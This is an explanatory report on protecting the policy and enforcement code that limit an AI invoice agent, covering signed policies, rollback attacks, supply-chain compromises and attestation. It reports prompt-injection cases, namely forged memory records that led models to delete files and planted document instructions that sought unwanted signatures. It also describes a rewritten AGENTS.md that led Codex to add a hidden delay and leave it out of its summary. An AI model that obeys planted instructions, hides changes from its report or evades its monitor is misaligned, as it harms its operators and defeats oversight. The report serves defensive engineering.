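The gateway keeps version 12 where the agent cannot write to it, but the file could be altered before it gets there, while it is being drafted, approved, stored or sent over the network. A digital signature lets the gateway check, just before loading the file, that the content is exactly what the approver signed, no matter how many servers and accounts have handled it since.

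### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function *H* turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing the limit in version 12 from 500 to 5,000 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

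A hash identifies the exact content of a file, which a file name cannot do. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) cites a flaw in a commercial code editor that shows the difference. The editor identified approved tool configurations by name, so an attacker could change one without the user being asked to approve it again.

A hash alone is little protection, because anyone who can replace the policy can usually replace the published hash as well. A signature adds a secret. The signer generates two linked keys, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*, and signs a file *M* by computing:

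σ = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*M*))

Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(*pk*, *H*(*M*), σ). The result is 1 if the matching private key produced σ for that hash, and 0 otherwise. The public key cannot produce signatures, so the gateway does not have to keep it secret. But the gateway must prevent the key from being replaced, since a tamperer who installed their own public key could sign any policy.

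### From an approved policy to a loaded one

Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* documents how a widely used open-source evaluator handles signed policies. The evaluator receives its rules in bundles, archives that contain the rules and the data they refer to. Suppose the finance director holds the private key and the gateway holds the public key. Version 12 would then go through six steps:

1. The signing tool puts the files into a canonical form, so that differences without meaning do not affect the hash. It parses JSON and YAML data and sorts the fields of every object alphabetically. It takes rule files as they are, byte for byte.
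2. It hashes each file and lists the file names with their hashes.
3. It signs the list with the private key and adds the signed list to the bundle.
4. The gateway downloads the bundle from a web server, which it polls regularly.
5. The gateway verifies the signature with the public key, which the operator supplied separately. It then checks that the list names exactly the files in the bundle and that every hash matches.
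6. If any check fails, the gateway keeps the policy it already has and reports the failure.

Comparing the list with the bundle's contents reveals an added file, such as one with a rule permitting larger payments. The signature also covers data, so the company could include the supplier register in the bundle. Approvals and running totals change with every payment, so they need some other protection.

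If the gateway keeps the old policy after a failed check, a corrupted download neither stops the invoice agent nor removes its limits. A gateway that starts without a saved bundle has no earlier policy to keep, so it has to fail closed.

The operator must also have turned on verification. If the configuration requires a signature, Open Policy Agent rejects unsigned bundles, so a tamperer can't avoid the check by removing the signature. Without that requirement, it loads unsigned bundles without any check. Some commands intended mainly for testing never verify signatures, so a policy that passes its tests may still have an invalid signature. Open Policy Agent also accepts the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. Operators should use SHA-256 or a longer SHA-2 hash.

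### Version 9 returns

The finance director signed version 9 of the company's policy, which let the agent pay up to $5,000 without approval. The company later replaced it with stricter versions, but copies remain in backups, on laptops and perhaps on the bundle server.

Suppose someone with access to the bundle server puts version 9 back. They don't need a private key, and they don't have to alter the bundle. The signature is valid, the list matches the files and every hash is correct, so the gateway loads it. When the $4,800 invoice arrives, the bank pays it and nobody in finance hears about it.

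Replaying an old signed policy in this way is called a rollback attack. It works because a signature shows only that the director once approved the content, not that the approval still stands. Two optional fields in the bundle do not prevent the attack. The signed list can include the time of signing, but Open Policy Agent does not use it for verification. The bundle can also name its revision, but this is an arbitrary label with no defined order, so the gateway cannot use it to tell which of two policies is newer.

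The company could retire the key that signed version 9. But if the same key also signed version 12, the director would have to re-sign version 12 with a new key, and every gateway would need the new public key before it could load any policy.

### How The Update Framework rejects version 9

The Update Framework is a specification for delivering software updates securely, begun in 2009 after two researchers had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It makes no assumptions about the content of the files it delivers, so it could carry a policy bundle. Four roles, each with its own keys, sign statements about the files, called metadata:

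| Role | What its metadata contains | Where its private keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of every role and the number of signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that clients may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of the targets metadata | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot metadata | Online, because an automated process signs it again at short intervals |

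Every piece of metadata has a version number and an expiry date. The client, here the gateway, stores the last metadata it accepted. Let *v* be the version number it has stored, *v′* the number on newly downloaded metadata, *e* the new expiry date and *t* the time at which the update began. Besides checking the signatures, the gateway requires:

*v′* ≥ *v* and *t* < *e*

Root metadata has to meet a stricter condition, *v′* = *v* + 1, so that the gateway follows every change of keys in order.

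Suppose targets metadata number 21 listed version 9 of the policy and number 30 lists version 12. Someone who controls the server but has no keys can try several things:

- Sending version 9 with the current metadata fails because the file's hash does not match.
- Sending targets metadata 21 with the current snapshot fails because the snapshot names number 30.
- Sending the complete old set, timestamp included, fails because the old timestamp's version number is lower than the stored one.
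- Withholding a new version 13 works for a while, and the gateway stays on version 12. The timestamp metadata soon expires, however, and the gateway then reports a possible freeze attack.

A freeze matters if version 13 contains an urgent correction, such as a monthly cap to stop repeated $400 payments. A shorter timestamp lifetime lets the company detect the freeze sooner.

The version counter protects only a client that has stored an earlier number. A newly installed gateway has no stored number, so it would accept a complete set of old metadata that had not expired. Anyone who can delete a gateway's stored metadata can put it in the same position, and anyone who can turn back its clock can make it accept expired metadata.

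An attacker can also exploit the counters by raising the version numbers so far that clients later mistake genuine updates for rollbacks, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. To recover, the root role issues new timestamp and snapshot keys, and clients then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot metadata and restart the count.

Giving each role its own key limits what a thief can do with one stolen key. The timestamp key is the most exposed because it is kept on a connected machine. Someone who steals it can prolong a freeze by continuing to sign timestamps for the current snapshot, but cannot approve a different policy.

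Requiring signatures from more than one key prevents a single stolen key or dishonest colleague from publishing a policy. The company could, for example, give targets keys to the finance director, the head of security and an auditor, and set a threshold of two signatures. The client counts each key only once, even if it was used to sign several times. Changing the root keys requires meeting the thresholds in both the old and new root metadata. If the old threshold is two and the new one is three, the new file needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new keys. The Update Framework states that there is almost no safe recovery if an attacker obtains enough root keys, and advises assuming that the affected machines have been infected.

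Open Policy Agent currently supports only one signature per bundle, but several people can sign the same policy in Kubewarden, a policy system for container clusters (SUSE, *Secure supply chain*). Kubewarden's policy server can require all the listed signatures or a minimum number of them (SUSE, *Verification configuration format*).

When a company has good reason to return to an old policy, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes publishing the old content again under a new epoch, a counter that only increases. The operator should never lower the minimum epoch that agents accept, because this would readmit everything revoked since. If finance wanted the $5,000 limit back for the year-end rush, it would issue the text of version 9 as version 13, with new signatures. The model requires two signatures before a change that widens what agents may do. It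 lets one authorised person tighten a limit immediately, on the grounds that an extra refusal creates no new security risk, although it can delay some payments.

### Signing the evaluator and the monitor

A genuine policy is of little use if the program that applies it has been altered. Operating systems can check programs much as the gateway checks policies. The developer signs the executable file, and before running the file, the system verifies the signature or looks up the file's hash in a list.

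*PS-UIE* (2026) describes a system of the second type for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so the host can't read it. When a program asks to execute a covered file, a separate monitor hashes the file. It then checks the request type, the file's role and the hash against a list of rules that allow or deny execution, with a default for anything the list omits. The list arrives in a signed package, and an epoch prevents anyone from installing an older list.

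Enforcement code needs the same protection against rollback to old versions as policies do, since an earlier release of the evaluator with a known bug still has a valid signature. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026), a paper on software for mobile radio networks, includes a sequence number in each signed package of compiled code. The operator sets a minimum number for each package and raises it to block a bad release.

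Checking executables works less well if the evaluator is a Python program. The operating system then starts the Python interpreter, whose signature remains valid whatever program it runs, and treats the evaluator's source as a text file. An edit that changed every "needs approval" to "allow" would pass a check that covered only executables.

The check therefore has to cover everything the interpreter may load as code, including the evaluator's source, every module it imports, cached compiled copies of those modules, native libraries, and start-up files. Start-up files are easy to forget because the evaluator's source doesn't reference them, but the interpreter can run them before the evaluator's first line, and their code has the same access to the process as the evaluator.

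Hashing each known file would still miss an added one. Python searches a series of folders for a module and uses the first match, so an added file can load in place of a genuine, unmodified module. The operator needs a complete list of permitted files and a fixed set of folders to search. The operator can get both by putting the interpreter, the evaluator and all its modules into one read-only image, signing the image, and starting the interpreter in a mode that ignores the user's own settings and folders.

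The length of the list of code to sign depends on where the monitor runs. If it runs in the gateway, the list covers one small program. If it runs inside the agent's process, the list must also include the agent framework and all its libraries. If the agent has a tool that runs model-written Python in the same process, no list can be complete, because some of the code does not exist until the model writes it.

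### Signed requests and signed memory records

Two experiments with agents tested signatures on tool requests and memory records. Neither protected a policy file, but both show how signature checks behave when someone submits old or altered material.

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, worked with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Their system turns each tool request into a manifest *M*, which contains the task, the tool and its permitted scope, and a timestamp. A signing service evaluates a set of yes-or-no rules:

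*C*(*M*) = *r*₁(*M*) ∧ *r*₂(*M*) ∧ … ∧ *r*ₖ(*M*)

The service signs the manifest only if every rule holds, and a verifier checks the signature before the tool runs. Accepted manifests go into a transparency log, an append-only record where an auditor can confirm that an entry is present without reading the whole log.

The researchers then removed one component at a time:

| Configuration | Invalid manifests accepted | Replays detected | Audit completeness |
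|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| No signing | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| No freshness check | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| No transparency log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| No canonical form | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

Without the freshness check, the system still verified every signature but missed more than three quarters of the replays. This weakness allowed version 9 to be accepted again.

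The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern because the workloads were synthetic and the published table of settings still has placeholders for the hash function and signature scheme. The 0.8% is also odd, since a correct signature check should accept practically no forged manifests. It more likely reflects a fault in the software or the test than a limit of cryptography. Verification succeeded only about 80% of the time, and Jamshidi and colleagues attribute many of the failures to delays in sending verifiers information about revoked keys. Such delays can hold up legitimate work in a system that fails closed.

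Their replay formula also fails to cover copies sent while the original request is still valid. It bounds the chance of a successful replay by ε/*T*, where *T* is how long a manifest stays valid and ε is the timing uncertainty. This bound shrinks as *T* grows, even though a longer validity period gives a copied request more time to be accepted. To catch copies sent during that period, a verifier has to record which requests it has already accepted, much as *Agenra* allows each approval to be used only once.

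Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied memory records, the notes an agent keeps between tasks and may later treat as instructions. In one test, a forged record claimed high authority and told the agent to delete a project's files. Under a permissive system prompt, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool every time. Rates were far lower with more varied wording, averaging 1.21% across 29 model endpoints under the scoring rule fixed in advance and 12.9% under a broader rule chosen later. Regardless of the rate, a model cannot tell from a record's text whether its claim to authority is genuine.

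Leong therefore placed a monitor outside the model that checks each record before the model sees it. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed and unsigned records. Leong calls this a test of whether deterministic checks work as designed and warns that it does not estimate how well they would withstand an attacker who adapts. A separate set of 473 attacks on the monitor exposed one implementation flaw, which Leong fixed. The revised paper does not include code or data, so nobody else can repeat the tests yet.

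Requests made with a valid credential could still be harmful. In 31 of 42 trials, a participant with a valid permission token got the agent to delete files that the token covered. Likewise, a foolish policy change requested from the finance director's own account will have a valid signature.

Canonical form, verification before use and refusal on failure work for policy files as they do in these systems. The timestamp check works less well. A tool request is needed for seconds or minutes, so a verifier can reject anything older. A policy may remain in force for a year, and a validity period that long could easily cover both version 9 and version 12, so policies need a version counter.

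Signed records could also protect the facts the evaluator relies on. If finance signs each approval together with the invoice number, supplier and amount, a compromised harness cannot forge an approval, though the gateway still has to reject reused ones.

### Keys an agent can reach

The protection that signing provides depends on who can use the private keys. Sambrook and Sovio examine agents that sign code changes and documents for their operators. The keys are often stored where any tool the agent calls can read them. A software vault stores a key elsewhere but loads it into a program's memory when needed, so anyone who copies that memory can get the key.

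A hardware keystore, such as a smart card or a security chip, creates the key internally and never releases it. A program sends data to the keystore and receives a signature. An agent therefore cannot leak the key, but it can request a signature the owner does not want, and the keystore cannot detect this.

The two researchers added several checks in front of the keystore and tested them with instructions planted in documents. On three models that were prone to following such instructions, the attacks' success rate fell from 18.1% of 144 runs to zero. The most dependable check needs no judgement by a model. Before the agent reads any outside material, the operator registers the hash of the document to be signed, and the system refuses to sign anything else. If nobody can know the document in advance, a person has to approve the request. A language model that judged whether a request matched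 the user's intent was much less reliable. It approved a substitute document in all 60 trials where the file had a plausible name.

The same problem arises if a company's build system automatically signs any policy that reaches its main repository. A coding agent with write access to the repository could raise the limit and get a valid signature for the changed policy without access to the key. Registering the hash of the text that the finance director has reviewed would prevent this. The Update Framework's rule that targets keys stay offline would also prevent it, because an agent cannot trigger a signature from an offline key. With either safeguard, the agent could still draft version 13, but a person would have to authorise it.

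### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing version 12 would preserve its mistakes, such as the missing limit on total payments or an error in translating the English text into rules. Similarly, a vendor can sign a malicious release as easily as a sound one.

The gateway verifies the policy when it loads it, then works from a copy in memory. By default, Open Policy Agent rejects requests to change a policy that came from a bundle. This blocks changes through its official interface, but not changes made directly in memory. The signed file on disk would still pass every check after such a change, so the company needs other evidence, such as attestation, to learn what is running.

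The verifier can also be faulty. Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in a Go implementation of The Update Framework. The implementation checked for rollbacks incorrectly for every role except root, so a remote attacker could make clients install old software, which the specification forbids.

Every chain of signatures also ends in something that no signature protects. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* lists trusted keys, revoked keys and minimum sequence numbers in an unsigned file. The project states that this file relies instead on file permissions and a minimum epoch recorded in the main configuration.

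For the invoice agent, signing greatly reduces what the company has to guard. The gateway can now detect changes made to the policy on the bundle server, over the network or in the backups. The verifier, the public key and the stored version numbers still need protection, and all three are on the gateway. An administrator there can replace the public key with their own and make the gateway accept a policy they have signed, without needing the finance director's private key.

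## Supply-chain controls on the enforcement code

Administrators can alter the gateway, and so can the people who write, build and distribute its software. Most of that software comes from outside the company, and those people can change it before it arrives. A vendor's signature does not rule this out, because someone may make the change before the vendor signs.

### From source code to a running evaluator

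Suppose the company's evaluator is a hundred lines of Python. It needs five things before it can check a payment:

- The source code is the hundred lines themselves, in a repository that records every change.
- The dependencies are libraries by other people, for instance one that reads the policy file and one that handles web requests. Most of them have dependencies of their own.
- The build system follows the project's build instructions and packs the result into an archive called a package.
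- The package registry stores each package under a name and a version number. The main public registry for Python is the Python Package Index, or PyPI.
- The installer picks a version of every package, downloads it from the registry or from a mirror (a copy of the registry), and puts the files on the gateway.

The evaluator's own hundred lines run in the same process as all its libraries, so any of them can monkey-patch the others. A date-formatting library can change "needs approval" to "allow" as easily as the evaluator's authors could. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse applies to the evaluator and its libraries combined.

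If an agent shares a Python environment with its monitor, a permitted package installation can put new code into the enforcement layer. In the opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan points out that a policy engine can permit an installation but cannot tell whether the package's contents match its description. The point is sound, though his company, ReversingLabs, sells package inspection.

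Even software that never runs on the gateway, such as a test tool or security scanner in the build system, can alter the package or steal the credentials for publishing it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models, and many organisations run it as a gateway. It can also contain enforcement code. *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, describes LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which are checks that a privileged user writes in Python and the gateway runs in its own environment.

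On March 24, 2026, at 10:39 UTC, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, on PyPI, followed soon after by a second, 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the initial evidence suggests that the attacker bypassed the project's build pipeline and uploaded both packages directly to PyPI. The source repository was clean, so reviewing its code would not have revealed the attack.

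In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the theft of the project's publishing credentials to a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a fixed version. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised version of Trivy ran during a scan and gave the attacker those credentials.

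The malicious code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what it found to a server that did not belong to LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also contained a start-up file that ran the code every time Python started in the environment where it was installed, even if the program did not use LiteLLM, according to NHS Digital's *CC-4761*, a British health-service security alert. The project and the registry describe only stolen secrets, but in an evaluator's environment the same code could also have altered verdicts.

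Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. NHS Digital puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. PyPI's figure deserves more weight than LiteLLM's because PyPI carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

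Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. The package normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in the period PyPI measured, so PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of installations took whichever version was latest. The download count is not a count of victims, since one automated build can download a package many times. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which fixes the versions of its dependencies, were unaffected.

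Seven weeks later, an attacker compromised Guardrails AI, a framework that developers use to validate a language model's inputs and outputs. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, states that an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI on May 11, 2026. Security researchers identified it within about two hours. The security company Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, attributes the release to an employee's stolen GitHub token, which the attacker used to start automated workflows. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their systems. This is limited reassurance, because malware that steals credentials can send them out without using the maintainers' servers. The maintainers still told affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

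Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) concludes that enforcement must be outside the agent's runtime. Traefik sells gateways, and LiteLLM is a gateway. Moving the evaluator to a separate machine protects it from the agent's dependencies, but the evaluator still has its own. The advantage of a dedicated gateway here is that it can have far fewer dependencies.

### A dependency that rewrote the agent's instructions

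A malicious library can also influence an agent without touching the enforcement layer. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. NVIDIA's security team wrote a malicious library and a small program that depended on it. The library ran while Codex was working on the program and rewrote AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that coding agents read.

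The developer had asked Codex only to change a greeting. Codex followed the new instructions in the file by adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving the delay out of its summary of the change.

NVIDIA reported this attack to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. OpenAI concluded on August 19 that it adds little to the existing risk of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the library could already run code, but argues that redirecting the agent is a new form of the same risk.

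OpenAI's argument is strongest when the library can already reach everything the agent can. It is weaker for the invoice agent, because a malicious library in the agent's spreadsheet converter has no bank credentials and cannot make a payment by itself. But it could get the agent to request one by rewriting the agent's instructions.

The gateway would still check that request, because an instruction file affects what the model attempts but not what the monitor permits. If the rewritten file told the agent to pay every invoice at once, version 12 would still hold a $4,800 payment for approval, though it would allow a fraudulent $400 payment.

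Whether a file belongs to the enforcement layer depends on which program reads it, not on whether it is written in prose or code. For example, a prose policy that a separate model applies to each payment is part of that layer.

### Valid signatures on malicious updates

In 2020, attackers compromised the build platform of SolarWinds, a company that makes network-management software. According to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, they installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. SolarWinds then signed the infected updates with its own key, so customers who checked the signature found it valid.

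The signature could not reveal the implant because it covered only the finished package. Provenance is a signed record of how a package was built. It contains the package's hash and identifies the build system, source and build instructions used. An operator can use this record to reject a package built from the wrong repository or by the wrong build system.

*Build*, part of version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, defines levels for this record. Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires provenance, but anyone can forge it. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform that signs the provenance, which protects against changes after the build. Level 3 also requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing secrets away from the build steps. These controls protect against many changes during the build.

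The difference between Levels 2 and 3 mattered on May 11, 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attackers' code got into a legitimate release build through storage shared with another build. The code then stole the credential that identified the release build and used it to publish the packages. Their provenance was cryptographically valid and named the correct repository, workflow and builder.

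Some reports described the packages as having valid Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project says that the build platform met only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route. This is a reasonable defence of the specification, but an operator who only checks that a signature is valid can't tell the two levels apart, and needs to know which one the platform actually meets.

Even at SLSA Level 3, the operator must trust the build platform. Reaching that level on GitHub currently relies on a shared workflow, so whoever controls the workflow becomes part of the trusted computing base. SLSA levels also don't extend to dependencies, so an evaluator built at Level 3 may load a library with no provenance.

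### Choosing what to install, and when

The simplest control is to pin every dependency to an exact version. PyPI recommends a lock file that also records each package's hash, so that the installer rejects any download that does not match. Version numbers alone would not stop a mirror from supplying different content.

Pinning also keeps a new release from reaching the gateway until somebody updates the lock file. Build tools should be pinned as well. LiteLLM pinned the dependencies of its Docker image but not the scanner in its build system, and has since been pinning its build tools.

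A pin does not help if the company updates it to a malicious release. Waiting before each update gives others time to find the problem, and PyPI suggests three days as an example. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious releases of LiteLLM and of telnyx, another package from the same series of attacks. PyPI quarantined telnyx after 3 hours and 42 minutes. The wait would not have protected SolarWinds customers, because the infected updates went unnoticed for months.

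Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with vulnerability scanning, so urgent fixes can skip the wait. The delay also depends on somebody examining new releases early. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and the first came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If every user waited three days, detection would depend more heavily on the researchers who scan new packages.

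A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, including indirect dependencies. Once someone discovers that a component is malicious, operators can use the list to find where it is in use, though the list itself does not identify malicious components. This would have saved time in March, because some users had LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package. LiteLLM published scripts that search old build logs for the two versions, which is much slower than checking a list of components.

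SLSA compares a bill of materials to an ingredient label and its own requirements to the food-safety rules that make the label credible. A bill of materials is only as reliable as the process that produced it, so a compromised build system could omit its own additions.

### Restricting who can publish and sign

Publishing credentials have often been long-lived tokens that work from any computer. PyPI (2025) reported in September that attackers had changed many projects' automated workflows to send such tokens to outside servers. The attackers obtained some tokens but apparently did not use them on PyPI, and PyPI invalidated them.

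Trusted publishing replaces these tokens. The project tells the registry which automated workflow may publish its packages, and the workflow receives a short-lived credential. LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted trusted publishing after their compromises. It makes a stolen credential much less useful, but an attacker who takes over a maintainer's whole account may be able to change the publishing settings. It also offers no protection if malicious code is already running inside the approved workflow, as in the TanStack case. PyPI recommends requiring a person to approve each release, which would give the maintainers a chance to stop an unplanned one.

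Sigstore is an open-source service for signing software. A build system proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. It signs the package with a temporary key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public transparency log. The project doesn't have to protect a signing key for years, and it can watch the log for signatures it did not expect.

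The attackers in the TanStack case also used Sigstore, which issued them a genuine certificate because they had the build's genuine credential. Nobody could tell from the log entry for such a signature that the project had never intended the release. According to SLSA, a better clue was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages had failed. An alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

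LiteLLM now signs its Docker images with Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, using one fixed key. It recommends that users fetch the public key from the repository using a commit hash. A tag, which is a readable name for a commit, can be moved to a commit with a different key unless the repository's rules prevent it.

### Linking the steps and repeating the build

A release may pass through review, testing, building and packaging on several machines, and someone could replace a file between two of them. In-toto, an open framework that also supplies the format for SLSA provenance, can check the whole sequence. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps and the keys allowed to perform each. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out, with their hashes. If a file should pass unchanged from step *i* to step *i* + 1, the verifier checks that:

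*H*(outputᵢ) = *H*(inputᵢ₊₁)

A hash mismatch shows that the file changed between the steps, but the check does not show whether a step did its work properly. For example, if malicious code controls the build, the build's record will contain the correct hash of a malicious package.

Repeating the build elsewhere can catch this. A build is reproducible if the same source *S*, dependencies *D* and instructions *R* always produce exactly the same package. For two independent builders, *A* and *B*, this means:

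*H*(Build_A(*S*, *D*, *R*)) = *H*(Build_B(*S*, *D*, *R*))

If only *A*'s build system contains an implant, the two hashes will differ. Developers usually have to remove harmless differences first, such as the build time recorded in the package. The comparison will miss the implant if both builders use the same compromised tool, a problem that worried Anderson's panel about compilers.

Some organisations, known as rebuilders, build open-source packages on their own systems and publish the results. SLSA notes that a user who installs a rebuilder's package avoids an attack on the original build system even if the build is not reproducible. The user has to trust the rebuilder's system instead.

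### Four ways to corrupt a release

The table compares these controls when the company wants to install a new release of a library that its evaluator uses. "Prevents" means the malicious file does not reach the gateway. "Reveals" means the control gives somebody evidence of the problem. The table assumes that the company has correct hashes, that it knows which repository, builder and signer to expect, and that each check runs before installation.

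| Control | File altered on a mirror | Publishing account stolen | Build system compromised | Harmful change accepted in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version with hash | Prevents | Misses once the pin is updated | Misses once the pin is updated | Misses once the pin is updated |
| Delayed adoption | Misses | Prevents if someone finds it in time | Prevents if someone finds it in time | Prevents if someone finds it in time |
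| Bill of materials | Misses unless it includes hashes | Reveals affected machines once the release is known to be bad | Reveals affected machines once the release is known to be bad | Reveals affected machines once the release is known to be bad |
| Trusted publishing | Misses | Prevents use of old tokens, but may miss a full account takeover | Misses | Misses |
| Sigstore signature and log | Prevents | Prevents | Misses, though an unexpected log entry may reveal it | Misses |
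| SLSA Build Level 2 | Prevents | Prevents | Misses | Misses |
| SLSA Build Level 3 | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents interference between builds, but misses a compromised platform | Misses |
| In-toto layout | Prevents | Prevents | Misses | Misses unless it requires a review |
| Reproducible build, repeated independently | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Misses |
| Required review of source changes | Misses | Misses | Misses | Prevents if the reviewer notices |

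LiteLLM belongs in the second column. The attacker had publishing credentials but had not changed the source, so the attacker's release would have lacked provenance from the project's normal pipeline. That would have been suspicious only if earlier releases had included it. SolarWinds belongs in the third column, where an independent rebuild is the strongest check. A rebuild is harder to arrange for commercial software because customers usually do not have the source.

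If the source code is already harmful, every check on the build and delivery can still succeed, because the build system packages the source as written. The SLSA specification gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project where a contractor with repository access added code that redirected money to himself. Review by a second person could have caught the change. Version 1.2 of the specification has a separate source track, which records who made a change and whether the required reviews took place. An operator can refuse releases without that record, but the record doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code.

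The company can start by removing every library the invoice gateway's evaluator does not need. It can then pin the rest by hash, wait a few days before routine updates, and require provenance where libraries supply it. Before installing an update, it can run the evaluator on payments with known answers, such as $400 and $2,000 without approval. This would expose a change that allows every payment, but not one that makes an exception for a single supplier's account.

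## The case for attestation and for logs kept elsewhere

Controls on source code, builds and installation act before the evaluator starts, so they don't prevent an administrator on the gateway from replacing the evaluator or the finance director's public key afterwards. The gateway can't reliably report whether it is intact, because altered software can return any answer. With remote attestation, hardware creates a signed record of what the gateway loads, and another machine checks it.

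### Measured boot

A measurement is a hash of a program or its configuration. In measured boot, each program that runs during start-up measures the next one before handing over control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force overview by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of start-up code in read-only memory that measures the bootloader, which measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel can then measure an application such as the evaluator.

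The measurements go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of special registers. Programs cannot write a value of their choice to these registers. According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project, the only way to change a register is to extend it:

*R*′ = *H*(*R* ‖ *H*(*d*))

Here *R* is the old value, *R*′ the new one, *d* the program or data, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The result depends on every measurement so far and on their order.

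If an administrator replaces the evaluator, the kernel measures the new file before running it, so the altered evaluator cannot keep its own hash out of the register. It can then add measurements, but Trusted Firmware's *Measured Boot Design* points out that nothing can remove or overwrite an earlier one. The firmware also writes each measurement to an event log. A verifier can recompute the register's value from this log and compare it with the register, which exposes any change to the log.

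Measured boot does not stop the altered evaluator from running. It also works only for things that stay the same from one start to the next, and TianoCore's rules exclude clocks and counters for that reason. The company could measure the evaluator, version 12 of the policy and the public key, but not the approvals or the running total.

### A payment service that asks for evidence

Suppose the company moves the bank credentials from the gateway to a payment service run by a different team. The service accepts requests only from a gateway with an approved measurement:

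1. The gateway starts, and its TPM records the measurements of the firmware, kernel, evaluator, policy and public key.
2. The gateway asks for access, and a separate program, the verifier, sends it a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
3. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is a quote.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the register values match an approved set.
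5. If everything matches, the payment service gives the gateway a credential that expires after ten minutes. Otherwise the gateway gets no credential and cannot pay anyone.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the same three checks as step 4. The nonce prevents an attacker from sending an old value from before the tampering, as GyroidOS's *Measured Boot and Attestation* explains. The quote should also cover a public key belonging to the gateway. Otherwise, the evidence could describe an intact machine while the credential went to another one.

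Under this arrangement, an administrator who installs their own public key changes the measurement, so the payment service rejects the gateway.

Legitimate updates also change the measurement. When finance issues version 13 or the company patches a library, someone has to approve the new value before the gateway restarts, or supplier payments stop. Someone also has to withdraw the old value, or the outdated software will still pass. A gateway with little software on it needs far fewer updates.

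Some companies already use a lighter form of attestation. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes SPIRE, a program that checks a process's user account, container image and other properties before issuing it a short-lived credential. The company Block runs it in production. SPIRE's checks depend on software on the same host, so a tampered host could mislead them unless something measures the host too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent could present valid credentials from a machine that somebody has altered. *AI Identity* adds that a valid credential identifies the process but gives no assurance about what it will do next.

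### Trusted execution environments

A TPM's evidence covers the whole machine, so the verifier has to approve the operating system along with the evaluator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) leaves the verifier less to approve, because the processor isolates a region of memory from all other software on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines. The region may contain one program or an entire virtual machine. The platform measures what it loads there and signs the measurement. The host's administrator can still switch the TEE off, but cannot use the host's software to change the evaluator inside it.

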